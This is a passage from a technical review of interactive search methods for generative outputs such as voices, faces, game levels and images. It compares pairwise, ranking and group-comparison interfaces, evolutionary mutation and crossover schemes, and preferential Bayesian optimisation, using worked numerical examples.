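In the text task, people used "I don't know" more often when they couldn't mark a tie. A typical participant used it about 1.1 times per article when ranking without ties and 0.2 times when ranking with them. Without ties, some people who saw no difference between two summaries apparently chose "I don't know" because they would otherwise have had to invent one.

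Satisfaction scores did not differ significantly between pairs and ranking with distances in either task, although Ou and colleagues conclude that people were more satisfied with sets than with pairs. For plain ranking in the text task, the paper's prose gives a mean satisfaction score of 74, against 64 for pairs, but its results table implies about 59 and 69 respectively. In the photo task, people felt they had given clearer feedback when ranking with distances, scoring it 83 against 69 for pairs, but there was no such difference in the text task.

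### The case for distances

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances when a person will answer only a few questions, and pairs when fast decisions matter most. They favor distances partly because each screen yields more comparisons and because answers can be compared across rounds. First place in round 3 can't be compared with first place in round 8 unless the two screens share a candidate, but "good" and "excellent" keep roughly the same meaning throughout. Ou and colleagues also argue that placing outputs on one visible scale shows people how their answers relate, which is easy to miss with four separate sliders.

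These are sensible reasons, but the experiment supports them only weakly. For all three ranking formats, the optimiser used only the order of the candidates and discarded distances, ties and "I don't know" answers. Any benefit from distances therefore had to come from people answering more carefully. An optimiser built to use distances could do better, so the format might be more useful than the experiment suggests.

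The formats also used different optimisers, with one for ratings, another for pairs and an extended version of the pairs optimiser for rankings. Ou and colleagues found that all three beat random search on four artificial problems, but this doesn't show that they use human answers equally well. A difference between pairs and rankings could come from the question, the number of outputs or the optimiser.

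Much of the claimed gain is in utility that the optimiser estimated from people's choices. Adding 10 to every utility wouldn't change the choices, so a higher average utility under one interface needn't mean people ended up with better photos.

Even these utilities aren't consistently higher for ranking with distances. In the text task, pairs score higher than ranking with distances in the paper's table, though its text reports the opposite. In the photo task, ranking with distances has the higher average over the whole search. But the trend lines in *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, end at 0.59 for ranking with distances and 0.64 for pairs.

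People's own ratings, which no optimiser inferred, were higher for ranking with distances than for four separate rating sliders, but probably because people used the two rating scales differently. One scale ran from "terrible" to "excellent", and the other from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the photo task, the gap was there when both groups were looking at settings from the Sobol sequence, and it shrank during the search. The trend lines start at 0.46 for ranking and 0.27 for the sliders, and end at 0.71 and 0.62.

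The optimiser also had little chance to affect the results. People in the text task stopped after about seven rounds, and the first four were fixed in advance, so it chose only about three screens. When they stopped, people ranking sets of four had seen about 24 summaries and people choosing between pairs had seen about 11, with no clear difference in satisfaction. These results are a good reason to avoid single ratings in a new system, but they don't show whether pairs or rankings are better.

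### Comparing whole groups

A person can also judge many outputs at once without ranking them. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues had people compare two groups of short robot videos. This was human-feedback training, but they had to make the same decision about what to show.

One interface arranges all the clips in a circular chart, with similar ones close together. The person clicks on a branch to select a group, removes any clips that don't belong, and chooses which of two groups is closer to the goal. The program then pairs clips from the two groups, using every clip at least once, and records a preference for each pair. Comparing a group of five clips with a group of eight gives eight preferences.

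Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary pairs, for 21 minutes each. They taught a simulated hopping robot to move right. This goal has a known score, so the researchers could count wrong answers. With groups, people supplied 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Robots trained from group comparisons averaged 1,043, against 648 for pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. With only ten participants, Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim this difference is statistically significant.

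The experts rated the group interface more efficient and more useful but found pairs easier to use. One of the most successful participants called pairs "less cognitively demanding", and another said the group interface took several rounds to get used to. These specialists had just had 30 minutes of training, so a member of the public choosing a voice would probably find the group interface even harder.

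The 86.7% figure also overstates how much more the program learned, because it counts recorded preferences and one answer can produce several. Kompatscher and colleagues tested this with simulated users on six robot tasks. With the same number of preferences for each method, comparing groups suggested by the program did significantly worse than comparing pairs. Simulated users who chose their own groups did better than both, although their lead over pairs was not significant. These users also had an unfair advantage, because they could see the robots' true scores when choosing groups. Grouping therefore seems to help mainly by collecting more preferences in the same time, and perhaps by letting people decide what to compare.

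### Breeding game levels or adjusting them directly

Users had even more control in the game-level study by Schrum, Volz and colleagues. The breeding screen shows 20 levels for *Super Mario Bros.* or 20 rooms for *The Legend of Zelda*. The user picks any number as parents, which pass unchanged into the next generation, and their offspring fill the remaining places. On a separate screen, the user can adjust a level's latent numbers one by one with sliders, or move along the line between two levels. Each segment of a Mario level has 5 of these numbers, and each Zelda room has 10.

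Twenty-two people tried to design the "coolest" level they could. They spent five minutes breeding and five minutes exploring directly, in alternating order, and then five minutes with both methods. Of the 21 who gave a preference, 13 thought direct exploration produced cooler levels. If the methods were equally good, 13 or more would favour direct exploration about 19% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference.

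Fourteen of the 22 participants thought having both methods led to even better levels, and only one did worse with both. But everyone used the combined version last, after ten minutes of practice. One person used the sliders to give two levels the features they wanted, then bred from them and found that the offspring kept those features. Another couldn't tell how changing the numbers would improve a level, so they ignored the sliders and got interesting results just by breeding.

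People who did use the sliders often complained that they couldn't predict the effects. Changing one number could turn a staircase into pipes, and one participant found it hard to move toward a goal such as having more enemies. The participants had no fixed target, so a surprising change could be a success. Surprises would be less useful to someone trying to reproduce a remembered voice, who would also face 256 sliders in VoiceX's original speaker embedding. Direct exploration is practical with 5 or 10 numbers because a person can try each one in a few minutes.

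### When pairs work better, and when larger sets do

For sound, pairs are more practical because people can't listen to several voices at once. Two five-second clips take 10 seconds to hear, but twenty take 100, and by then the listener's memory of the first voice is fading. Long videos have the same problem, though short silent clips can play side by side, as they did in the robot study. Text falls in between because people have to read summaries one after another but can glance back at them. This may be why sets of four took less time per new summary than pairs did.

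Pairs are also easy to explain, and each answer takes little effort. But one pair supplies only one winner, so a breeding program has to rely on mutation, as VoiceX does, or cross the winner with a candidate from an earlier round. Picking several candidates from a larger set supplies parents for crossover in the same round. It also helps people who want to combine features, such as the hair from one face and the expression from another.

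Larger sets suit pictures best, since people can reject most of a screen at a glance. They are especially useful early in a search, when the candidates differ widely and many are obviously wrong. Later, the candidates may be faces that differ only in the shape of the mouth. Twenty near-copies are tiring to look through, and the difference is easier to see in two large pictures side by side. A designer could therefore start with a full screen and switch to pairs once the person keeps choosing similar pictures.

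## Turning choices into the next candidates

After each answer, the program builds the next screen by deciding which candidates to keep, how to combine them, how much to change them and whether to add unrelated ones. Four published algorithms show the main ways of doing this, in spaces of 2 to 20 settings.

### One parent and one child

After the opening choice between a male and a female voice, VoiceX tests the preferred voice, called the parent, against one alternative per round. The alternative is a mutation of the parent in 80% of rounds and a newcomer, a random voice, in the other 20%. Mertes and colleagues mutate the parent by adding Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve centred on zero) to its 10 principal components. The program then converts the result back to 256 numbers and plays the two voices in turn. The voice the user chooses becomes the next parent.

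In 20 rounds after the opening choice, a user hears about 16 mutations and 4 newcomers. The paper doesn't give the standard deviation of the noise, which largely determines whether the search works, so anyone rebuilding VoiceX has to find a suitable value by trial.

### Twenty candidates and a slider

Deep Interactive Evolution shows 20 images at a time, each made from 20 latent variables. Bontrager and colleagues build each new screen in four steps:

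1. The user selects any number of images as parents and sets the mutation slider.
2. The program keeps the selected images.
3. It fills all but two of the remaining places with children. Uniform crossover takes each of a child's numbers from one of two selected parents at random, and each child then has a 50% chance of mutation.
4. Two newcomers complete the screen.

If someone selects three images, the next screen shows those three, 15 children and 2 newcomers. Two parents that differ in all 20 numbers could have about a million different children even without mutation. Selecting only one image gives much less variety, because crossing an image with itself changes nothing. About half of its 17 children are not mutated either, so nearly half the next screen consists of exact copies.

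The paper's pseudocode differs from its description in two ways. As printed, it would add 17 newcomers in the three-image example, for a total of 35 images, which is presumably a slip. It also mutates the selected images instead of keeping them, so the user can lose a favourite.

Bontrager and colleagues value crossover because a user can select a face that is wrong overall but has one feature they want. They warn that children can be surprising because the latent variables don't act independently. In an introduction to evolution strategies, Beyer and Schwefel (2002) discuss two theories of why crossover helps. The first is that it combines good features from different parents, though researchers have had trouble finding test problems that support this. The second is that it preserves what the parents have in common, since a child must inherit any value that both parents share. If the second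 theory is right, a user who wants a particular jaw is more likely to get it by selecting several faces that have it, even if their hair is wrong.

### Duels between parent and child

Differential evolution, an optimisation method from the 1990s, changes a candidate by an amount based on the differences between other candidates. It requires only a judgement of which of two candidates is better, but early interactive versions still had people choose among eight at once. Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, proposed showing a person the two candidates and letting them pick the survivor.

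Ibáñez-Berganza, Amico and Loreto (2019), in *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness*, used such duels to let people shape a face they found attractive. For each face f in the population, the program picks two other faces, f₁ and f₂, and makes the child

v = f + μ(f₁ − f₂),

where μ is the mutation factor. Suppose that f is at (0.50, 0.60), f₁ at (0.80, 0.30) and f₂ at (0.40, 0.50). The difference between f₁ and f₂ is (0.40, −0.20). With μ = 0.15, the program adds (0.06, −0.03) to f, so the child is at (0.56, 0.57). The person sees f and its child side by side, and the winner takes f's place. A generation is complete when every face has had its duel.

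A second parameter, the crossover probability ρ, is the chance that each setting receives the change instead of keeping the parent's value. The face study set ρ to 1, so every setting changed. It used 28 faces, each with 10 settings for the positions of facial features, and ran for 10 generations. This required 280 choices and took about 25 minutes.

The steps get smaller without a preset schedule. If the faces have a standard deviation of s in each setting, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so a step of 0.15 times that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.21s. The steps are large at first because the faces vary widely, and they shrink in proportion as the person's choices bring the faces closer together.

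But the faces can converge in the wrong place, where the steps are too small to move them away. According to the supplement to *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness*, a small population, a small μ and a high ρ make the search converge quickly, but the result depends more on chance. A larger population matches the person's taste more closely but requires more choices. The supplement also suggests adding a small random change of constant size to every child so that the steps never shrink to zero.

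This extra change would also solve a problem with small populations. When ρ is 1, every child moves along a difference between existing candidates. Twenty-eight faces give up to 27 independent directions, which is more than enough for 10 settings, but eight faces give at most seven. A program that used eight faces to save time could therefore never reach most of the space, however many choices the person made.

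Takagi and Pallez tested their method on simulated users whose preferences had four overlapping peaks. With 16 candidates and 3 settings, it became significantly better than three rival genetic algorithms after about 10 generations, or 160 choices at 16 duels per generation. With 5, 7 or 10 settings, this took about 40 generations, or 640 choices. Takagi and Pallez put the practical limit at 10 to 20 generations, or perhaps 30, so a real user would usually stop before seeing any benefit with 5 or more settings.

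Their version also builds each child from the best member of the population. The simulation could look up which member was best, but a person who only compares parents with their own children never identifies the best of the 16. Finding it would take another 15 comparisons per generation. The face study avoids this by building each child from its own parent.

### Averaging the chosen emotions

Zhou and colleagues search only two settings, arousal and valence. The listener selects the speech samples that best fit a target emotion, and the program carries them over unchanged. It fills the remaining places with children made by the formula

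e = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + Δ,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the selected coordinates and the weights w are random numbers that add up to 1. The mutation Δ shifts arousal and valence separately, each by a random amount between −M and M. In the first generation, M is 0.20.

The paper doesn't give the population size, so suppose there are six samples and both coordinates run from 0 to 1. A listener looking for their own version of "sad" selects sample A, with arousal 0.30 and valence 0.25, and sample B, with arousal 0.40 and valence 0.35. The program keeps both and makes four children:

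| Weights of A and B | Weighted average | Mutation | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | (0.33, 0.28) | (+0.08, −0.11) | (0.41, 0.17) |
| 0.2, 0.8 | (0.38, 0.33) | (−0.15, +0.04) | (0.23, 0.37) |
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.35, 0.30) | (−0.02, −0.17) | (0.33, 0.13) |
| 0.9, 0.1 | (0.31, 0.26) | (+0.19, +0.06) | (0.50, 0.32) |

If the listener's ideal is at (0.35, 0.15), sample A is 0.11 away and sample B is 0.21 away. The third child is 0.03 away and the first is 0.06 away, so the next screen offers two clear improvements. Averaging A and B could not have produced either child, because every average has a valence of at least 0.25. Most of the change came from mutation, which at this strength moves a child by 0.15 on average, slightly more than the distance between the two parents.

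Averaging the selected candidates helps more when there are more settings to search. Beyer and Schwefel explain that each selected candidate has usually moved partly toward the target and partly sideways. The sideways errors point in unrelated directions, so averaging partly cancels them and keeps the movement toward the target. An equal average of four candidates can halve the sideways error. With two settings, there is little to cancel because there is only one sideways direction, compared with nine when there are 10 settings.

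After each generation, the program multiplies M by 0.9, stopping at a floor of 0.05:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation strength M | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.131 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

Participants typically finished within three rounds. M is still 0.162 at generation 3, or 81% of its starting value, and it reaches the floor only at generation 15. The program used 0.162 only for a fourth screen, and the samples on the third screen came from mutations of up to 0.18. Mutation was therefore nearly constant for most people, so the results are little evidence of whether shrinking it helps.

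Multiplying by 0.5 instead of 0.9 would bring M to its floor at generation 3. That would suit a listener whose first selection was close to what they wanted, but someone who started far away might be unable to get there. Any fixed schedule has this weakness because it depends only on the number of generations, not on the listener's answers.

### Steps that are too small or too large

A very small mutation gives the person two outputs that look or sound identical, while a very large one loses earlier progress because the result has so little in common with its parent. Beyer and Schwefel use the term "evolution window" for the range of step sizes in between, where the search advances well.

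Small random steps are the most likely to improve a candidate, but they improve it very little. If utility changes smoothly, their success rate approaches 50% as they shrink. The table shows this trade-off for one parent and one child with 10 settings each, assuming that utility depends only on distance to the target and that the person always picks the nearer candidate.

| Step length, as a share of the distance to the target | Chance that the child is nearer | Average reduction in distance per round |
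|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 38% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 28% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 6% | 0.7% |

The best step is about 40% of the remaining distance, so steps have to shrink as the search approaches the target. Beyer and Schwefel ran a search over 10 settings without shrinking the steps. It started about 32 units from the target and added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each setting, which makes a typical step about 3 units long. The search improved steadily for a while and then almost stopped. At 2 units from the target, a typical step overshoots, and only about 1% of mutations bring the search nearer. VoiceX would have the same problem if its noise stays constant, and the VoiceX paper mentions no adjustment.

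Deep Interactive Evolution leaves the adjustment to the user, who can move the slider to the left when the images are nearly right. This makes sense because the user can see whether the children look too similar or too different, but it adds a decision to every screen. In differential evolution, the step size depends on how spread out the population is, which is a good guide only if the faces are gathering around the target.

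### The one-fifth success rule

A program can also infer the right step size from how often the child wins. The success rate falls as the steps get longer, so frequent wins suggest the steps are too short, and rare wins suggest they are too long. In the 1960s and 1970s, the engineer Ingo Rechenberg calculated the success rate that gives the fastest progress in two simple test problems. The best rate is about 27% when quality depends only on distance from the target, and about 18% in a narrow corridor with quality rising along its length. Rechenberg proposed 20% as a compromise.

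Beyer and Schwefel give the original procedure. The program keeps the step size constant for a set number of rounds and counts how often the child wins. If the child wins more than a fifth of the rounds, the program increases the step size by dividing it by a factor between 0.85 and 1. If the child wins fewer than a fifth, the program reduces the step size by multiplying it by the same factor. When there are many settings, Beyer and Schwefel suggest using as many rounds as there are settings.

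This is slow for a human user. Ten rounds give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Even if the true rate is exactly one in five, the number of successes will differ from two about 70% of the time, and the program will make a needless change.

*Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (Auger and Hansen, 2013) analyses a version that adjusts the step size after every comparison. If the child wins, the program multiplies the step size by a number γ greater than 1. If the parent wins, it divides the step size by the fourth root of γ. With γ = 1.5, a win makes the next step 50% longer and a loss makes it about 10% shorter. One win and four losses cancel exactly, so the step size holds steady when the child wins one time in five.

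Auger and Hansen proved that, for a broad class of problems with a single peak, this method reaches the target from any starting point and any initial step size. They also proved that the distance to the target shrinks by a constant proportion per round in the long run. The method uses only comparisons, so a person's utilities can have any scale as long as their order is right.

The rule depends on several conditions that a search with a human user may not meet:

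- There must be one parent and one child, with the better one surviving. Other arrangements have different ideal success rates.
- One step size must suit every setting. If a small change in one component transforms a voice while a large change in another is barely audible, no single size works well for both.
- Sufficiently small steps must succeed more than a fifth of the time. Otherwise the program keeps shrinking the step without ever finding one that works.
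- The comparisons must be correct, at least in the version that Auger and Hansen analysed.

People can break the third condition even when their preferences are smooth. Once the steps are too small to hear, the answer depends on how the person breaks ties. Someone who picks at random will choose the child half the time, so the rule will lengthen the steps again, but someone who always keeps the familiar voice will never choose the child, and the rule will shrink steps that are already inaudible. A "same" button would solve this, because the program could treat a tie as a sign that the step is too small and lengthen it.

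The program should also exclude random newcomers when it calculates the win rate. In VoiceX, a fifth of the children are random voices, and late in a search these almost always lose. If mutations win 25% of the time and newcomers never win, the combined rate is 20%. The rule would then leave the step size unchanged, although it would lengthen the step if it used only the mutations' 25%.

### Keeping the best candidate

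Elitism only requires the program to give the best candidate a place on the next screen. Without it, the user can lose a favourite by chance. Under the pseudocode for Deep Interactive Evolution, each selected image has a 50% chance of mutation. An exact copy may still appear among the children if the program draws the same image as both parents and doesn't mutate the result. Even so, a user who selects three images will lose any given one about one time in five. With the slider near zero, the altered image may look almost the same, but at a high setting it can look quite different.

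Bontrager and colleagues report that the best image was sometimes lost and that elitism was one of the two features users requested most. They add that people who can't save their best images explore more cautiously. Each bold choice risks losing an image the user wants to keep.

A program can single out a favourite to keep only if the user has identified it. Murray and colleagues ask participants to mark all the faces on each screen that show the target emotion, and then to choose the single best match. The next screen of ten contains that best match, five faces bred from the selections and four new ones. Zhou and colleagues keep everything the listener selected, which needs no second question but leaves fewer places for new samples.

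In VoiceX and in differential evolution, the comparison itself provides elitism, because a parent is replaced only if the person prefers its child. A mistaken click can do more damage in VoiceX, which holds only one voice and can therefore lose the result of the whole search. In the face study, which holds 28 faces, a mistaken click affects only one of them. An undo button or a list of earlier winners would give VoiceX most of the same protection.

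### What newcomers cost

Entirely new candidates take up space that could have gone to improving the current best. How much they slow the search depends on the format. In Deep Interactive Evolution, two of the 20 images are entirely new, and the user can dismiss them at a glance, whereas in VoiceX each new candidate takes a whole round.

A newcomer in VoiceX is also useful only if it beats the current voice. When the screen shows more candidates, a newcomer can be useful without being the best, because a user may select a poor face for its hair and let crossover pass the hair on. Newcomers are therefore worth including throughout a search that uses crossover, but VoiceX could probably stop including them after the first several rounds.

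The other popular request from users of Deep Interactive Evolution was a button for drawing a new batch of random images without losing the features they had already found. This would let people add random images only when they are stuck.

Differential evolution and the method of Zhou and colleagues add no newcomers. This matters little with two settings, because early mutations of up to 0.20 in each direction cover a good part of the space, but with 10 settings all the variety in the search has to come from the first population.

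### Matching the algorithm to the settings and the medium

The choice of algorithm hardly matters with two or three settings. Weighted averages with mutation are easy to program, and a few speech samples per screen are enough. The mutation could stay constant for the first few screens, as it nearly did for most participants in the emotion study.

For sounds controlled by about 10 settings, comparing one parent with one child is the most practical arrangement, but it is slow. Even at the best step size, the idealised search in the table needs about 30 rounds to halve the distance to the target. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of settings, so 20 settings would need about 65 rounds and the full 256-number speaker embedding nearly 900. This kind of search therefore depends on having few settings and a good starting voice.

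With pictures, larger screens save many rounds. Suppose a screen shows the current best image and 17 mutations of it, in a space of 20 settings. If the person can pick the image closest to the target, one screen reduces the distance to the target by about 8%, compared with about 1% for a pair, so one screen replaces seven or eight pairs. People can usually look over 18 pictures faster than they can make seven choices. With five-second voice clips the advantage disappears, because the screen takes 90 seconds to hear and the pairs take 70 to 80. Deep Interactive Evolution therefore suits images with around 20 settings, provided that the program keeps the selected images unchanged and mutates every child of a single parent.

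Differential evolution works well when people can make a few hundred quick choices and the researcher wants to map the range of results they like. It is less suited to finding one good output, because it divides the choices among too many candidates. The 280 choices in the face study gave each face only ten duels, and in the idealised model ten duels bring a candidate at most about 20% closer to the target. Progress would be faster if preferences depended on only a few of the settings.

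Takagi and Pallez recommend their method for sounds and films, which people have to judge one after another. Smells are similar. In *User's favorite scent design using paired comparison-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, the user smells two scents and picks the better one. *Interactive differential evolution using time information required for user's selection* applies duels to a fragrance mixed from six aroma sources and also uses the time each choice takes. Each pair is easy to judge, but a full search can take a long time. Sixteen candidates over 10 generations require 160 duels, or almost 27 minutes of listening for five-second clips, not counting the time spent deciding.

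For diffusion models, the practical choice is to blend the parents' whole noise sequences, as in *Diffusion Crossover*. The person waits a long time for each population, so it makes sense to show many pictures per screen.

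## Learning a person's preferences in order to pick the next comparison

Evolutionary programs use each choice once and then discard most of the information in it. VoiceX keeps the winning voice but no record of the losers, so it may offer a near-copy of a voice that the listener rejected five rounds earlier. Preferential Bayesian optimisation keeps every answer and uses it to update an estimate of how much the person would like each possible setting, including those they haven't seen. The program then uses this estimate to choose what to show next. González, Dai and colleagues (2017) named the method in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, though researchers had been fitting similar models to people's choices since 2005.

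### From utility to the chance of winning

Each setting x has a utility f(x). Someone who judged perfectly would always choose the candidate with the higher utility. Choice models allow for imperfect judgement by adding a new random error to each utility at every comparison and assuming the person picks the candidate with the higher total.

Psychologist Louis Thurstone's model, from 1927, draws the errors from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that a person prefers a to b is then

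P(a beats b) = Φ( [f(a) − f(b)] / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 appears because both candidates have an error. The Bradley-Terry model uses a different error distribution, which gives a simpler formula:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[f(a) − f(b)]).

Under Bradley-Terry, two candidates with equal utility each win half the time, a candidate whose utility is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose utility is higher by 3 wins 95%. Thurstone's model with σ = 1.2 gives 72% and 96% for the same differences, so the choice between the two models rarely matters. Bradley-Terry also extends to screens that show more than two candidates. The chance of picking candidate w from a set is e^f(w) divided by the sum of e^f over the set, so a picture with a utility of 1 is picked over three pictures with a utility of 0 about 48% of the time.

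### Estimating settings nobody has seen

These formulas cover only the candidates on the screen. To estimate the rest, most programs use a Gaussian process, which treats the utilities of all settings as one large set of normally distributed values, with similar values at nearby settings. A common choice makes the correlation between the utilities at x and x′ equal to

exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) ),

where the length scale ℓ controls how far one answer carries. To update the estimate, the program multiplies the probability of each possible utility curve by the probability that this curve gives to the choices the person made. The result has no simple formula in general, so programs usually approximate it.

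The program also needs a rule for picking the next candidate. The most popular is expected improvement:

EI(x) = average of max(0, f(x) − f(best)),

taken over all the curves that are still plausible. A setting can score well because its estimated utility is high or because the estimate is very uncertain, so the rule balances refining a good result against trying something new.

### Three comparisons on one setting

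Suppose a voice generator has a single setting, pitch, with six possible values from 0 to 1, and the listener is imagining a voice at 0.65. Before the first round, the utility of each pitch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The length scale is 0.3, and the program uses Thurstone's model with σ = 0.3. The winner of each round stays on, and the pitch with the highest expected improvement becomes its challenger. The table gives the estimated utilities after each answer.

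| Pitch setting | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 0.8 beats 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| After 0.8 beats 1.0 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| After 0.6 beats 0.8 | −0.43 | −0.23 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.54 | −0.05 |

The first answer raises the estimates for the whole upper half. The best challenger is then 1.0, with an expected improvement of 0.23, compared with 0.12 for 0.6, which is closer to the losing voice. The listener still prefers 0.8. This choice lowers the estimate for 1.0 and raises the estimate for 0.6, which the listener hasn't heard, from 0.22 to 0.60. The estimate for 0.6 rises because utility that falls from 0.8 to 1.0 may well increase from 0.8 toward 0.6. The program therefore plays 0.6 next, and the listener prefers it. A smooth curve through the final estimates peaks at about 0.62, close to the target.

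A mutation of 0.8 in the third round would have been as likely to go up as down, despite the listener's last answer. The model used that answer, but only because its length scale suited the problem. With ℓ = 0.05, the correlation between settings 0.2 apart would be almost zero, so hearing 0.8 would give almost no information about 0.6. Programs often estimate ℓ from the person's answers too, but early in a search they have few answers to use. One remedy is to carry over information from earlier searches, as *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) does.

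### Choosing an informative pair

González and colleagues use an exploration rule that looks for pairs where the model's estimate of the winning probability is uncertain. This uncertainty usually shrinks once the person has answered similar questions. The rule doesn't simply pick the pair whose result is hardest to predict, because the choice between two equally good candidates stays unpredictable however often the person compares them.

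Exploration alone wastes questions on candidates that are clearly poor. González and colleagues also tried a form of expected improvement that scores each candidate by its average chance of beating a random opponent. This is slow because the program has to refit the model twice for every pair it considers, once for each possible answer. It also tends to keep choosing the current favourite. They propose instead a form of Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible utility curve at random and puts that curve's best setting in the next pair. The plausible curves differ widely early in a search, so the program tries varied settings. As the curves become more alike, it concentrates on the best region.

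*PrefGen* (Helbling, Rozell and colleagues, 2023) makes the problem easier by using a stronger assumption, that the person has one ideal point and that utility depends only on the squared distance from it. The model then has to estimate only that point's position, not a whole curve. The program places the next two faces at equal distances on either side of its current estimate, along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain. Each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining possibilities, much as in a binary search.

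Helbling and colleagues tested their rule for choosing pairs on two attributes, a face's age and the direction it was turned, with 30 simulated choices per search. With random pairs, about 6% of all possible combinations were closer to the target than the final estimate, compared with less than 0.01% when the rule chose the pairs. The simulated user always preferred the face nearer the ideal point, as the model assumed, so the test shows that choosing pairs well helps when this assumption holds, but not whether it holds for real people.

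### Coping with more settings

Bayesian optimisation works poorly with many settings, because a few dozen answers give little information about most of a large space. Zhou, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Melody Composition with Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization*, put the practical limit at around 20. Their melody generator has 512 settings, so they trained a second network on 284 two-bar fragments from ten songs to compress those settings into 4.

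In each round, the program offers the current favourite and four new melodies. It finds the settings with the highest expected improvement and places the new melodies 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way from the favourite to those settings. The user picks the best melody and can then change individual notes by hand. The program converts the edited melody back into settings and records that the user prefers it to everything else on the screen, so one correction can move the search somewhere the program would not have suggested. In 100 simulated searches, the results were reasonably close to the target after about 20 rounds. Two novice composers tried the system, and both said it gave them ideas. One liked hearing the options run from similar to different, and the other wanted to control how different they were.

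Nakashima and colleagues deal with the same problem in SwipeGANSpace by changing one principal component of a face at a time. Each component has its own small preference model. The remaining question is which component to vary next, and they treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. The program varies the component with the highest score

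Uᵢ = r̂ᵢ + √(0.5 ln t / Nᵢ),

where r̂ᵢ is the share of rounds in which changing component i produced the preferred image, Nᵢ is the number of times the program has tried it, and t is the round number. In round 20, a component with 6 wins in 10 tries scores 0.60 + 0.39 = 0.99. A component with 1 win in 2 tries scores 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37, so the program varies that one, because two tries are too few to dismiss it. It then uses the component's own model to choose a new value and leaves the other components at their best values so far.

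The screen shows one face at a time, and the user swipes right if it is better than the previous face or left if it is worse. This suits a phone, but even a rejected face becomes the standard for the next comparison, which one participant found irritating. Comparing against rejected faces also weakens the bandit algorithm's evidence, since a new face may win only because the last one was bad.

In simulations, the bandit made no significant difference with 4 components but got closer to the target with 8 and 16. Fourteen people then made avatars for jobs such as lawyer and teacher, comparing up to 50 images each time. With 4 components, their median efficiency rating for the bandit version was 2 points higher than for the alternatives on a seven-point scale. In the larger space, it was 1 point higher. They found the bandit's images hard to tell apart and took longer to choose than with random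 faces. One person who wanted different glasses complained that everything else kept changing.

### Warping an image toward the one in mind

A modern diffusion model has far more settings than StyleGAN's 512. MultiBO, the system in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, starts with the best image the user could get from a prompt. It then searches for a geometric warp, which can shift, scale, rotate or bend the picture, instead of searching over the image's roughly 16,000 latent numbers. MultiBO applies the warp to the network's internal features during the first fifth of the denoising steps, so the network can still turn the distorted layout into a natural image.

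The user sees four images per round for 50 rounds and picks the one closest to the target, or several if they seem equally good. The program updates its Gaussian process using the formula for larger screens. Like the melody system, it spreads the next candidates between the current best and the point with the highest expected improvement. It also adds random changes in the directions where estimated utility varies fastest, to keep the four images from looking alike.

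Thirty volunteers who had not done the searching then compared the finished images from eight methods with the targets. The closest image scored 1, the second closest 2, and all others 3. MultiBO averaged 1.31 with human choices and 2.36 when the choices were based on LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity. Human choices also produced images closer to the target as measured by LPIPS, at a distance of 0.55 compared with 0.59. This is surprising, because the automatic version could measure every candidate's distance from the target directly. It suggests that always picking the best-scoring candidate can be a poor way to search, as Woolley and Stanley found with the skull image from Picbreeder.

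When the same optimiser searched a 100-number subspace of the latent numbers instead of the warps, the final distance was 0.67, so the choice of what to search mattered a great deal. Showing two images at a time instead of four gave 0.68, but each of those searches also showed half as many images in total. Six images did about as well as four, and ten did worse, at 0.64, perhaps because people chose less carefully from a crowded screen.

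### Asking about features

A warp can't turn a watercolour into a photograph. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* describes a system that can let the user choose between features like these, because a language model proposes the features during the search. For a hiking app's icon, the user might first choose between pictures of a mountain, a backpack and a boot. The system adds each answer to a list of requirements and finally turns the list into a prompt.

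To decide what to ask, the language model imagines many complete descriptions that fit the answers so far. The program then scores each feature by multiplying its importance by its entropy, a measure of how much the imagined descriptions disagree about it:

score = importance × −Σ p log₂ p,

where each p is the share of descriptions with a particular value. If they split evenly between day and night, the entropy is 1 bit. If 90% of them are photographs and 10% are paintings, it is 0.47 bits. With an importance of 0.4 for lighting and 1 for style, the scores are 0.40 and 0.47, so the program asks about style, even though it can already guess the likely answer.

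In an experiment with 128 people, half used this system and half wrote their own prompts. The system's users rated the match with their intentions 19.8% higher, and workload did not differ significantly between the groups. However, they found only 53% of the questions useful. Most of the benefit probably came from asking questions at all, not from the entropy rule used to score them. In simulations on professional design tasks, one measure of similarity to the target image rose from 0.47 with the original prompt to 0.60 when a language model chose its own questions, and to 0.61 with the entropy rule.

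### Searching one direction at a time

A program can also choose comparisons systematically without modelling utility. *Coordinate descent* improves one setting while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next. *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent* uses it to synthesize voices for people who have lost their own, for instance after throat cancer, and have no earlier recordings.

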